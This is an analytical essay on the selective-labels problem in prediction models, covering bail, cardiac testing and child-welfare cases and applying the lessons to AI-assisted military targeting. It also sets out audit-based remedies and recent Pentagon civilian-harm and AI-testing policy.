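A model trained only on released defendants can misjudge risk because judges know things that the court file omits. Suppose judges release young defendants only if a parent comes to the hearing, and the file records the defendant's age but not whether a parent came. The young defendants in the data will look safer than young defendants in general, and the model might recommend releasing all of them.

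*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposes a way to compare an algorithm with judges despite such gaps. The method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases, and the lenient judge releases 900 defendants while the stricter one releases 800. The court learns how all 900 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved. A researcher has the algorithm rank those 900 by risk and removes the 100 with the highest scores, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 800, as many as the stricter judge released. If 120 of these 800 committed a crime or missed court, compared with 150 of the stricter judge's 800, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

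The researcher never has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. But the comparison provides no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, and it is fair only if both judges hear the same mix of cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* includes tests on criminal justice, health care and insurance data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic, a useful shortcut without a full theory behind it.

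In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied several techniques to bail decisions, including comparing judges who received cases almost at random. In one simulated policy, an algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. These figures depend partly on estimates, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

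Judges may also have aims other than reducing total crime. A judge might worry mainly about violent crime, or about jailing one racial group more than another, and an algorithm that did better on total crime could do worse on those aims. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

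### Testing only some of the patients

In medicine, the test that settles a diagnosis is often invasive or expensive, so doctors order it mainly for patients who test positive on an initial test. This skews estimates of the initial test's accuracy, a problem called verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983, long before machine-learning researchers wrote about bail.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a cheap test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test flags 60 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags but only a tenth of the others.

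| | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Diseased, not flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Share of diseased patients flagged | 60% | 94% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 10% | 53% |
| Share of flagged patients with the disease | 40% | 40% |

A researcher who studied only the biopsied patients would think that the test caught nearly all disease and raised false alarms for half of healthy people. Both conclusions are badly wrong. Only the test's precision, in the last row, is correct, because doctors checked everyone the test flagged.

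If the doctors chose the tenth at random, the researcher can correct the figures by counting each biopsied patient in the unflagged group ten times. If they chose patients who looked ill, the same correction would exaggerate the number of missed cases. If they biopsied no unflagged patients, the researcher could not make the correction, and the test would appear to catch all disease because every confirmed case would be one it had flagged. Likewise, if an armed force confirmed fighters only among the people it attacked, its targeting classifier would appear never to have missed one.

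### A heart model that ranked patients backwards

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a case where a model did well on tested patients but was worse than useless for untested ones. They studied acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and other sudden reductions in blood flow to the heart. The first examination includes an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, but doctors have to insert a catheter to see blocked arteries.

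The researchers took three existing ECG models and trained them further on data from 2,437 emergency-department visits after which doctors had catheterised the patient. The models learned to predict from the ECG which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits after which the patient had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no definitive diagnosis, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as a substitute outcome.

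They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The three models got 0.740 to 0.770 among the catheterised patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among the untested ones. In the untested group, patients who later had a serious event tended to have lower risk scores than those who didn't.

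Schubert and colleagues explain this by what the doctors could see and the models could not. Some coronary disease leaves the ECG looking normal. Doctors catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. The odds that such a patient has hidden disease therefore change with the decision to test:

odds among tested patients = odds among all patients × (chance of testing if diseased ÷ chance of testing if not)

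Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs and 100 of them have hidden disease. Doctors test 90 of the diseased patients and 90 of the 900 others. Half of the tested patients are diseased, compared with about 1 percent of the untested. Suppose also that 40 percent of patients with abnormal ECGs are diseased and that doctors test 90 percent of them regardless of other signs.

| | Diseased, normal-looking ECG | Diseased, abnormal ECG |
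|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 50% | 40% |
| Untested patients | 1% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal-looking ECG meant higher risk. If a hospital then used it on untested patients, the model would rank their risk in reverse order.

In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal score for tested patients from known probabilities, to rule out model-fitting errors. When 70 percent of the disease was invisible to the model and doctors chose whom to test mainly by other signs, the score's AUROC among untested patients was 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance. This reversal occurred only when invisible disease and selective testing were combined.

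The researchers also trained models on ECGs from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries. The dataset distinguishes types of coronary disease. Models trained to recognise three categories of heart attack did fairly well on the untested emergency patients, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it rated riskiest, 5.7 percent had a serious event, compared with 34.3 percent of the tenth it rated safest.

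The substitute outcome makes these results harder to interpret, since patients can have a serious event for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. The unstable-angina model also did worse than chance at predicting such events among the catheterised patients, with an AUROC of 0.402, so the change of outcome probably explains part of the reversal. The model did even worse among the untested patients, as expected if the proposed mechanism is right.

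A targeting model could develop the same fault. Suppose troops investigate men with ordinary phone habits only when an informant has named them, and many of those men turn out to be fighters. A model trained on the phone records of everyone the troops investigated could learn that ordinary phone habits indicate a fighter. If an agency then applied the model to a whole population, it would flag ordinary people.

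A medical decision can produce the outcome that seems to justify it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats predicting recovery after cardiac arrest as a particularly high-stakes case of selective labels. If doctors expect that a comatose patient won't recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies. The death matches their prediction, but it isn't evidence that the patient could not have recovered. When officials record an unidentified dead man as an enemy, the entry matches the decision to strike in much the same way.

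### Cases that no expert would investigate

Comparing lenient and strict judges reveals nothing about defendants whom every judge jails. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes in such cases, and tries the idea on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

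The hotline receives more than 15,000 calls a year, and call workers decide which ones need an investigation. The county was developing risk models to help them. The outcome to predict was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, and the researchers had this information only for calls that had led to an investigation. Their data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables per report.

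The researchers first trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions, which the county had recorded for every call. Where the model put the chance of an investigation below 5 percent, they assumed the workers were right that none was needed. They added these cases to the training data as if they knew no placement would have followed. In one version, they also gave more weight to investigated cases of a type that workers seldom investigated.

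On the real data, the additions made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could predict few of the workers' rejections with such confidence, so there was little to add. The method helped in a partly artificial version of the data, where the researchers had set the outcomes so that confident rejections were always correct. That experiment is more useful as a warning, because a model trained without the additions made serious errors on the rejected calls that tests on the investigated calls did not reveal.

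*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines two further difficulties. First, what looks like agreement among workers may be one person's habit, for example when the same person answers most of the calls at night. The paper checks for this by estimating how much a prediction would change if each worker's decisions counted slightly more. A prediction that depends heavily on one or two workers does not reflect a consensus. Second, workers who do agree may share the same mistakes or prejudices, and the paper acknowledges that the observed data alone can't show whether they do.

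The other difficulty is that placement in care is an imperfect measure of danger. A child can be in danger without the authorities placing them in care, and a social worker's visit may make the home safer. If a child isn't placed, that therefore doesn't mean the call worker was wrong to ask for an investigation.

### Would the corrections work for strikes?

To compare the officers who approve strikes, researchers would need officers who handled similar cases, differed in strictness and worked for a force that found out who had died. The public totals for the US drone campaigns, Operation Haymaker and Gaza aren't broken down by officer. Cases probably don't reach officers at random either, because officers serve in particular regions and at particular times. Officers may also be strict for different reasons. One might refuse a strike because children are nearby and another because he doubts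 that the target is a fighter, and only the second refusal is relevant to the classifier's precision.

The Lavender system in Gaza may have accidentally produced a better comparison. One Israeli officer said that the military attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. Some people therefore became targets because others had run out, although the evidence against them had not changed. Analysts could have compared them with people attacked on other days to estimate how quickly precision fell as the threshold dropped. But the military had reportedly stopped checking who died in strikes on junior militants, so analysts would have had no outcomes to compare.

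Another correction is to model the missing outcomes using cases where somebody learned the truth. Coston and colleagues, who study lending, say this requires that the recorded information account for every factor that affected both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case have some chance of getting a label.

Some cases could supply such labels. When the US Coast Guard boards a suspected smuggling boat, it finds out what the boat is carrying. If the military chose its targets from similar boats on similar intelligence, the share of boarded boats without drugs would be a reasonable estimate of the share of destroyed boats without drugs. If the military fired only on boats with the strongest intelligence against them, that estimate would be too high. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know why each boat was destroyed or boarded. The prisoners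 from the Haymaker raids could have provided similar evidence about people found near a target, with the same difficulty.

Correcting for unseen outcomes depends heavily on whether the record contains everything the decider saw. Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the misleading heart model in their simulation by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones. When they judged resemblance by the ECG alone, the AUROC stayed at 0.378. When they also used the extra clinical sign that had influenced the doctors, it rose to 0.638. Strike records are unlikely to be complete enough for the second approach. Even the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria had gaps in its strike logs and sometimes struggled to find its own video, and an analyst may not write down every detail that made a man look suspicious.

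The condition that every kind of case can get a label probably fails too. Investigators may learn who died in a city such as Kabul, but there may be no verified case like that of a man killed alone at night in a remote valley. A model could estimate his status only by assuming that what investigators learned in cities also applied in the valley.

Relying on consistent experts would be the most dangerous of these corrections for strikes. Crews and analysts who watch the same video, with the same ideas about how militants behave, can all make the same mistake. In the Kabul strike, the same confirmation bias affected both the decision to fire and the assessment afterwards, so agreement between the two was weak evidence. The reported US counting rule also went much further than the hotline method. De-Arteaga and colleagues accepted the experts' judgement only where it was nearly unanimous and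 meant that no investigation took place, whereas the counting rule had officials accept the attackers' judgement about every man whom nobody cleared, including men whose identity an investigation could have established.

Partial identification reports the full range of answers that the data allow, and it needs the weakest assumptions. Its basic form requires correct labels for the people whom investigators identified and an accurate count of the rest. Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* cites work by Rambachan and colleagues that uses these differences to evaluate risk scores.

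Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants and a fifth of those released commit a crime. If the judge had released everyone, between 18 and 28 percent of all defendants would have committed one. A stricter judge with the same mix of cases releases 70 percent, and a tenth of those released commit a crime. Based on the stricter judge's records alone, the figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. The lenient judge's range lies entirely inside that one, so the stricter judge's records do not narrow it further in this example.

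If a permissive officer approved 90 percent of proposed strikes, and investigators later established the target's status in one approved case out of ten, they would know the status of only 9 percent of the proposed targets. The range would be 91 percentage points wide. A force would have to verify far more of its strikes before comparing officers would be very useful.

### What a court finds out and a strike record may not

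All of the corrections start from a group of people whose outcomes are known. The comparison with strikes is weakest on this point.

| Decision | Outcome usually known for | Outcome usually unknown for |
|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Released defendants | Jailed defendants |
| Heart catheterisation | Tested patients | Untested patients |
| Child-welfare investigation | Investigated children | Children whose calls workers rejected |
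| Air strike | The dead whom somebody identifies | The other dead, and most people not attacked |

In the bail data, the outcomes also come largely from people other than the judge. Police report a new arrest, or a clerk notes that the defendant didn't appear. These records are imperfect, since police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, but the judge doesn't decide whether the prediction came true. After most strikes, the attacking force assesses its own decision, often with the same video and intelligence that led to it. A researcher who removed all the default labels from a strike record might have too few verified cases left to use any of the methods above.

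In one respect, outcomes should be easier to recover for strikes than for bail. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist for everyone but remain hidden from outcomes that exist only if the decision-maker accepts a person. A jailed defendant never had the chance to commit a crime on release, so there is no fact for an investigator to discover. But there is a fact about whether a man killed in a strike belonged to an armed group, and his relatives, his former comrades or someone who reads the group's captured papers may know it. The journalist Azmat Khan documented the dead of Tokhar, in Syria, more than two years after the bombing.

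### Why more of the same data does not help

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on cases held back from training. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it misses errors that come from how people selected the cases, because the same selection affected the test data. If the developers of the three heart models had tested them only on catheterised patients, they would have seen AUROCs of 0.740 or better and might have used the models throughout the emergency department.

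D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data used to evaluate a new model come from the decision system the model is supposed to improve. The problem therefore affects automated lending, hiring and medical diagnosis as well as targeting. Even a fair comparison with past decisions may cover only the cases that past decision-makers chose to examine.

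More data of the same kind would increase the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The ideal score in the heart simulation was equivalent to training on unlimited tested patients, and it still ranked the untested ones backwards. A few hundred outcomes from untested patients would have exposed the problem.

People who make predictions without computers also need to learn the outcomes. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment in which people had predicted reoffending about as accurately as statistical algorithms. The result was nearly the same under similar conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether each answer was right. Predicting reoffending from a written description is a different task from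 identifying fighters on video, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Strike analysts, however, often wait much longer than the participants did to learn the right answer, and in many cases they never learn it.

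## Ways to restore a check on errors

An armed force that wants to measure its targeting errors can usually find out whether some of the people it killed were combatants. The methods differ in cost and in what they can measure. All of them work better if the force stops recording its guesses about who was killed as facts.

### An "unknown" category

The easiest change is to the form that staff fill in after a strike. It would offer "unknown" alongside "fighter" and "civilian", and staff would enter "fighter" only if they could cite evidence. They would also record the date of that evidence, because the intelligence that prompted a strike can't be used to check its own accuracy.

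Commanders could then compare units. If one task force fails to identify 20 percent of the people it kills and another fails to identify 80 percent, the second has much weaker grounds for any success rate it reports. Keeping these records would add a few minutes per entry and make the totals less impressive.

US Central Command has counted this way at least once, for 60 of the 80 dead at Baghuz.

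An enemy might claim that everyone listed as unknown was a civilian, but propagandists can already claim any number, and a government that has published its count of unknowns can at least show when a claim exceeds it. A bigger risk is that staff will hide mistakes by listing probable civilians as unknown. The force could make this easier to notice by re-examining unknown cases after a fixed period and publishing how many changed category.

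### Random audits of strikes

Most inquiries into civilian harm begin with a complaint, so they miss deaths that nobody reports. In an audit, an office outside the unit picks strikes at random from the full log, and investigators visit each site to establish who died. The office picks the strikes after they have taken place, so crews can't take special care over the ones that investigators will examine.

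If 20 of 100 audited strikes hit the wrong people, the estimated error rate is 20 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 12 and 28 percent. The margin depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of strikes. Auditing 100 of the more than 14,000 coalition strikes in Iraq, less than 1 percent, would still have given a margin of 8 points. Halving the margin would take 400 audits.

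Finding no errors in a small number of audits doesn't show that errors are rare. If 30 audits find none, the true error rate could still be about 10 percent, because a force that got one strike in ten wrong would have a 4 percent chance of passing 30 audits in a row. Statisticians use the shortcut that after n audits without an error, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so a force would need about 300 clean audits to claim an error rate below 1 percent.

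Auditors should record people mistaken for fighters separately from bystanders, and count people as well as strikes. Suppose 80 correct strikes killed two fighters each, and 20 mistaken ones killed eight civilians each. The force was wrong in 20 percent of its strikes, but half of the 320 people it killed were civilians it had mistaken for fighters.

A simple draw may include few strikes of the kind that worries people most. If a force carried out 900 strikes on named targets and 100 signature strikes, a random sample of 100 would contain only about ten signature strikes. The office could instead audit 50 of each type. If investigators found errors in 10 percent of the strikes on named targets and 40 percent of the signature strikes, the overall rate would be:

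0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

The raw error rate in the sample would be 25 percent, which overstates the overall rate because half the audits were of signature strikes.

### When investigators cannot reach a site

Some sites will be too dangerous to visit. Suppose investigators can't reach 30 percent of the sites in the sample, and 20 percent of the strikes they can check were wrong. The error rate for the whole sample is then between 14 percent (0.7 × 20), if all the strikes at the unreachable sites were correct, and 44 percent, if all of them were wrong. With 100 strikes in the sample, sampling error widens the range to roughly 7 to 54 percent.

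Reaching more of the difficult sites would improve the estimate more than auditing extra easy ones. If investigators got the unreachable share down to 10 percent and still found errors in 20 percent of the rest, the possible range for the overall error rate would narrow to between 18 and 28 percent, before sampling error. Later visits and local partners can help investigators reach these sites. But investigators shouldn't replace an unreachable site with an easier one, because strikes in dangerous areas may have a different error rate.

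Witnesses may lie out of loyalty to an armed group or fear of it. Interviewing them separately and checking names against hospital and civil records reduces the problem. Selecting strikes at random also helps, because an enemy who wants to stage an atrocity can't choose which ones the auditors examine.

Even careful auditors make mistakes. If they recognise 90 percent of the wrong strikes but also condemn 5 percent of the correct ones, a measured error rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 18 percent:

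(0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.18

The force would have to estimate the auditors' own error rates from cases with firm proof, such as a captured membership list or an admission by the armed group.

Governments object that outsiders lack the secret intelligence that shows a dead man was a fighter. An audit team can include people with security clearance who work outside the strike unit's chain of command. They could use secret evidence obtained after the strike, such as a call in which enemy commanders mourn the man, and give no extra weight to the intelligence that prompted the strike.

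Audits are the most expensive remedy because they need investigators, interpreters and protection. For comparison, ProPublica reports that all of the Pentagon's civilian-protection work cost an estimated $80 million a year before the recent cuts, a tiny part of the defence budget.

### Predictions written down before the strike

Before a strike, analysts could record how likely they think the target is to be the right man, how many other people they expect to be there, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. People outside the unit would later compare these predictions with the results.

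Suppose analysts write down a 90 percent chance for each of 50 strikes, and auditors find that 35 hit the right man. The analysts were right only 70 percent of the time, so they were overconfident. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

(35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9²) ÷ 50 = 0.25

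A perfect forecaster scores 0. The analysts' confident forecasts scored 0.25, no better than writing down 50 percent every time. If they had written 70 percent each time, they would have scored 0.21. The same exercise could have shown whether a confidence level above nine, like the one on the request to kill Qari Munib, was informative.

A written prediction also makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence afterwards. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, analysts could have written down what the blast should look like with and without explosives in the car. They would then have been less free to treat any large flash as proof of explosives.

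Writing predictions down takes minutes in a planned strike but may be impossible when troops are under fire. The predictions can be scored only if somebody learns the outcomes, so this remedy depends on audits or something like them. And if commanders approve only strikes rated at least 90 percent, analysts will be tempted to raise lower ratings to 90. Scoring by outsiders would expose this inflation but might not stop it.

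### Is human approval enough?

The Pentagon usually answers worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person makes the decision. An official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The article also reports that an unpublished April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

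A good reviewer can catch a model's mistakes, but nobody can tell from the approvals alone whether reviewers are doing so. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 people, of whom 800 are fighters, and reviewers reject 100:

| | Reviewers who reject at random | Reviewers who spot mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Non-fighters rejected | 20 | 80 |
| People approved | 900 | 900 |
| Fighters among those approved | 720 | 780 |
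| Precision after review | 80% | 87% |

Both groups approve 90 percent of the proposals, but the first only adds delay. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out whether at least some of the people they approved as targets, and preferably some they rejected, were combatants. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that humans must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Results from the field would be the best basis for that confidence, but they don't exist yet when a proposal is approved.

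### Running a model without acting on it

A force can also have a model select people without acting on its selections. Engineers date the model's output and lock it away, and the force continues to use its usual methods. Months later, someone compares the output with what troops have learned from prisoners, captured documents and attacks. Hospitals often test diagnostic software this way before doctors rely on it.

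This is the only one of the remedies that directly measures how many fighters a model misses. Suppose troops capture 200 people and establish the status of all of them:

| | Fighters | Not fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 45 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 105 |

Forty-five of the 60 people the model flagged were fighters (75 percent), and it missed 35 of the 80 fighters (44 percent).

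The model's 75 percent precision would not apply to a whole population, because troops had other reasons to capture these people and 40 percent of them were fighters. Suppose a district has 10,000 adults, 200 of them fighters, and the model makes errors at the same rates. It would flag about 113 fighters and 1,225 other people, so its precision would be about 8 percent. A fair trial therefore has to include people whom troops did not already suspect, such as a random sample of people passing through a checkpoint.

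Interrogators must not see the model's scores. If they know that the model flagged a prisoner, they may question him harder or doubt his denials. The trial would then partly measure their trust in the model.

The method suits the boat strikes well. Before the Coast Guard boards a boat, analysts could record whether they would have recommended destroying it, and the search would show whether it was carrying drugs. The method works much less well in a purely aerial war, because a force with no troops on the ground captures few people. A trial's results also go out of date when people's habits change, as they did in Gaza during the war.

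During the trial, the force gives up any strikes that only the model would have suggested. The trial also subjects everyone in the district to the same mass surveillance as real use of the model, because it requires scoring all of them.

### Independent lists of the dead

Journalists, hospitals, charities and relatives compile lists of the dead that do not depend on the attacker's record. In a statement to the US Senate, the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2022) pointed out that outside groups often interview survivors and visit sites, which gives them information the Pentagon lacks. It also said that the US military was highly sceptical of such groups and sometimes dismissed claims without doing a simple internet search.

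Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many deaths neither contains. Suppose list A has 300 names, list B has 200, and 120 names appear on both. List A contains 120 of the 200 people on list B, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of everyone who died, the total is 300 ÷ 0.6, or 500. The general formula is:

estimated deaths = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both

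The two lists together contain 380 different people, so about 120 deaths would be missing from both.

Biologists use the same calculation to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes, among other things, that both lists cover the same place and period and that researchers match names correctly. If different spellings hid 20 of the 120 matches, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600. If a propagandist instead added 50 invented people to list B, none of whom appeared on list A, it would rise from 500 to 625.

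The hardest assumption to meet is that being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails if both lists rely on the same hospital, or if some deaths are easier for both lists' compilers to find. The next table shows an invented case with 1,000 deaths, half in a city and half in remote villages. Each list contains 80 percent of the city's dead and 20 percent of the villages'.

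| | City | Villages | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On list B | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On both lists | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Two-list estimate | 500 | 500 | 735 |

A researcher who ignored the difference between city and villages would miss more than a quarter of the dead. Estimating each area separately gives the right total, but only if the researcher knows which differences matter. With three or more lists, researchers can model some of the ways the lists depend on each other. Even then, the overlap gives no information about people who had no chance of appearing on any list, such as a family that died with nobody left to report it.

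These methods estimate how many people died, not how many were fighters. To help measure targeting errors, recorders need to match each name to a particular strike and find evidence of the person's role. Without releasing its files, the government could compare an outside list with its own intelligence and publish how many names it accepts as civilians, disputes or can't classify. An outsider with a security clearance could examine the evidence on the disputed names.

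Groups that record casualties also need someone to receive their lists. When Airwars tried to send records of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, which oversees the boat strikes, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to deal with such reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm rules

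The United States has adopted rules that could support several of these remedies. On 25 August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which created new institutions and procedures, as described in the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the plan aims to make the Pentagon able to respond to civilian harm in any operating environment, not only in counterinsurgency, so planners were supposed to prepare for dangerous terrain.

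In December 2023, Austin turned the policy into a standing instruction, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which assigns responsibilities and sets procedures. The instruction implements a requirement that Congress wrote into the defence act for 2019, so a defence secretary can't simply abolish the policy. In February 2025 the acting Army secretary recommended that Congress repeal that requirement, ProPublica reports, but the Joint Staff disagreed.

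The instruction binds the Pentagon but not the CIA. In its 2022 statement, the Center for Civilians in Conflict said that civilian harm from the CIA's covert strikes is virtually never investigated.

The third reform was the presumption of civilian status in the 2023 Law of War Manual. Its effect depends on how much information commanders require before they set it aside. In the boat strikes, officials considered a link to a listed group sufficient. The presumption also doesn't apply to how staff record the dead.

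### The staff who were supposed to apply them

A defense secretary can weaken a policy he can't abolish by removing the people who carry it out. In early 2025, Pete Hegseth asked US commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the civilian-harm programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine chose the mildest cut and two asked to keep the whole programme, according to ProPublica. By the time the war with Iran began in 2026, the staff had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had one person left of 16, although it had said it needed at least nine.

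Other accounts differ in detail. Truthout puts Central Command's earlier staff at ten, and the Czech site natoaktual.cz, summarising a Politico report, gives the remaining total as fewer than 40. The Czech site also reports the Pentagon's explanation that combat headquarters will take over the functions. That could work, and might bring the staff closer to the decisions, but one person can't adequately review the strikes in an air war.

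The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which collects data and trains troops, shrank from 40 people to nine. Its staff say they are not allowed to investigate major incidents, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. One such incident was the US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed more than 100 children on the first day of the war. Early reports on the Pentagon's inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by August 2026.

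The Pentagon also dropped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Troops now use systems such as Maven, made by the software company Palantir, to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. A defence official called this a "better layer of protection". The software may well find a school on a map faster than an analyst can, but to know whether it protects people better, the Pentagon would have to compare its assessments with what investigators find after strikes. The database would have been a natural place to keep the results.

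The Pentagon still reports some civilian deaths. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that count includes no deaths from the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that an international group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the group.

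The programme may partly recover. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, who would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. ProPublica reports that the same commanders endorsed the proposal, but the Pentagon did not respond to questions about it.

### Testing rules for weapons and software

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons that can select targets with some independence to be tested rigorously under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. Testing continues after a weapon enters service. The department's test director has to set standards for collecting data from the field, and the armed services have to watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

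These duties resemble the feedback that strike records lack, but they may not apply to the software where that feedback is most needed. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it arguably doesn't cover a program that ranks people for an analyst, who then passes a name to a bomber crew. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

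The directive mainly addresses "unintended engagements". If a model picks the wrong man, an officer approves the strike and the missile hits that man, the weapon has done what the officer intended. A tester could record a success unless somebody also checked who the man was.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. The summary also says that American and Russian diplomats removed a provision from a draft United Nations text on AI weapons for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

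Testing offices have lost staff as well. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the test director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. A Government Accountability Office review, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), found that the smaller Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

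The reviewers also surveyed officials running ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon's guidelines encourage such monitoring, and without it nobody would notice if a model became less precise in the field.

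Congress may move some of the testing to a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would create the command and give it its own authority to test the systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would be close to the people who use the systems, which should make trials more realistic, but they would also work for the organisation that wants the systems to succeed.

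The Pentagon is planning its own similar command. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two officials leading it wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts. This principle is sensible if someone establishes whom the systems hit.
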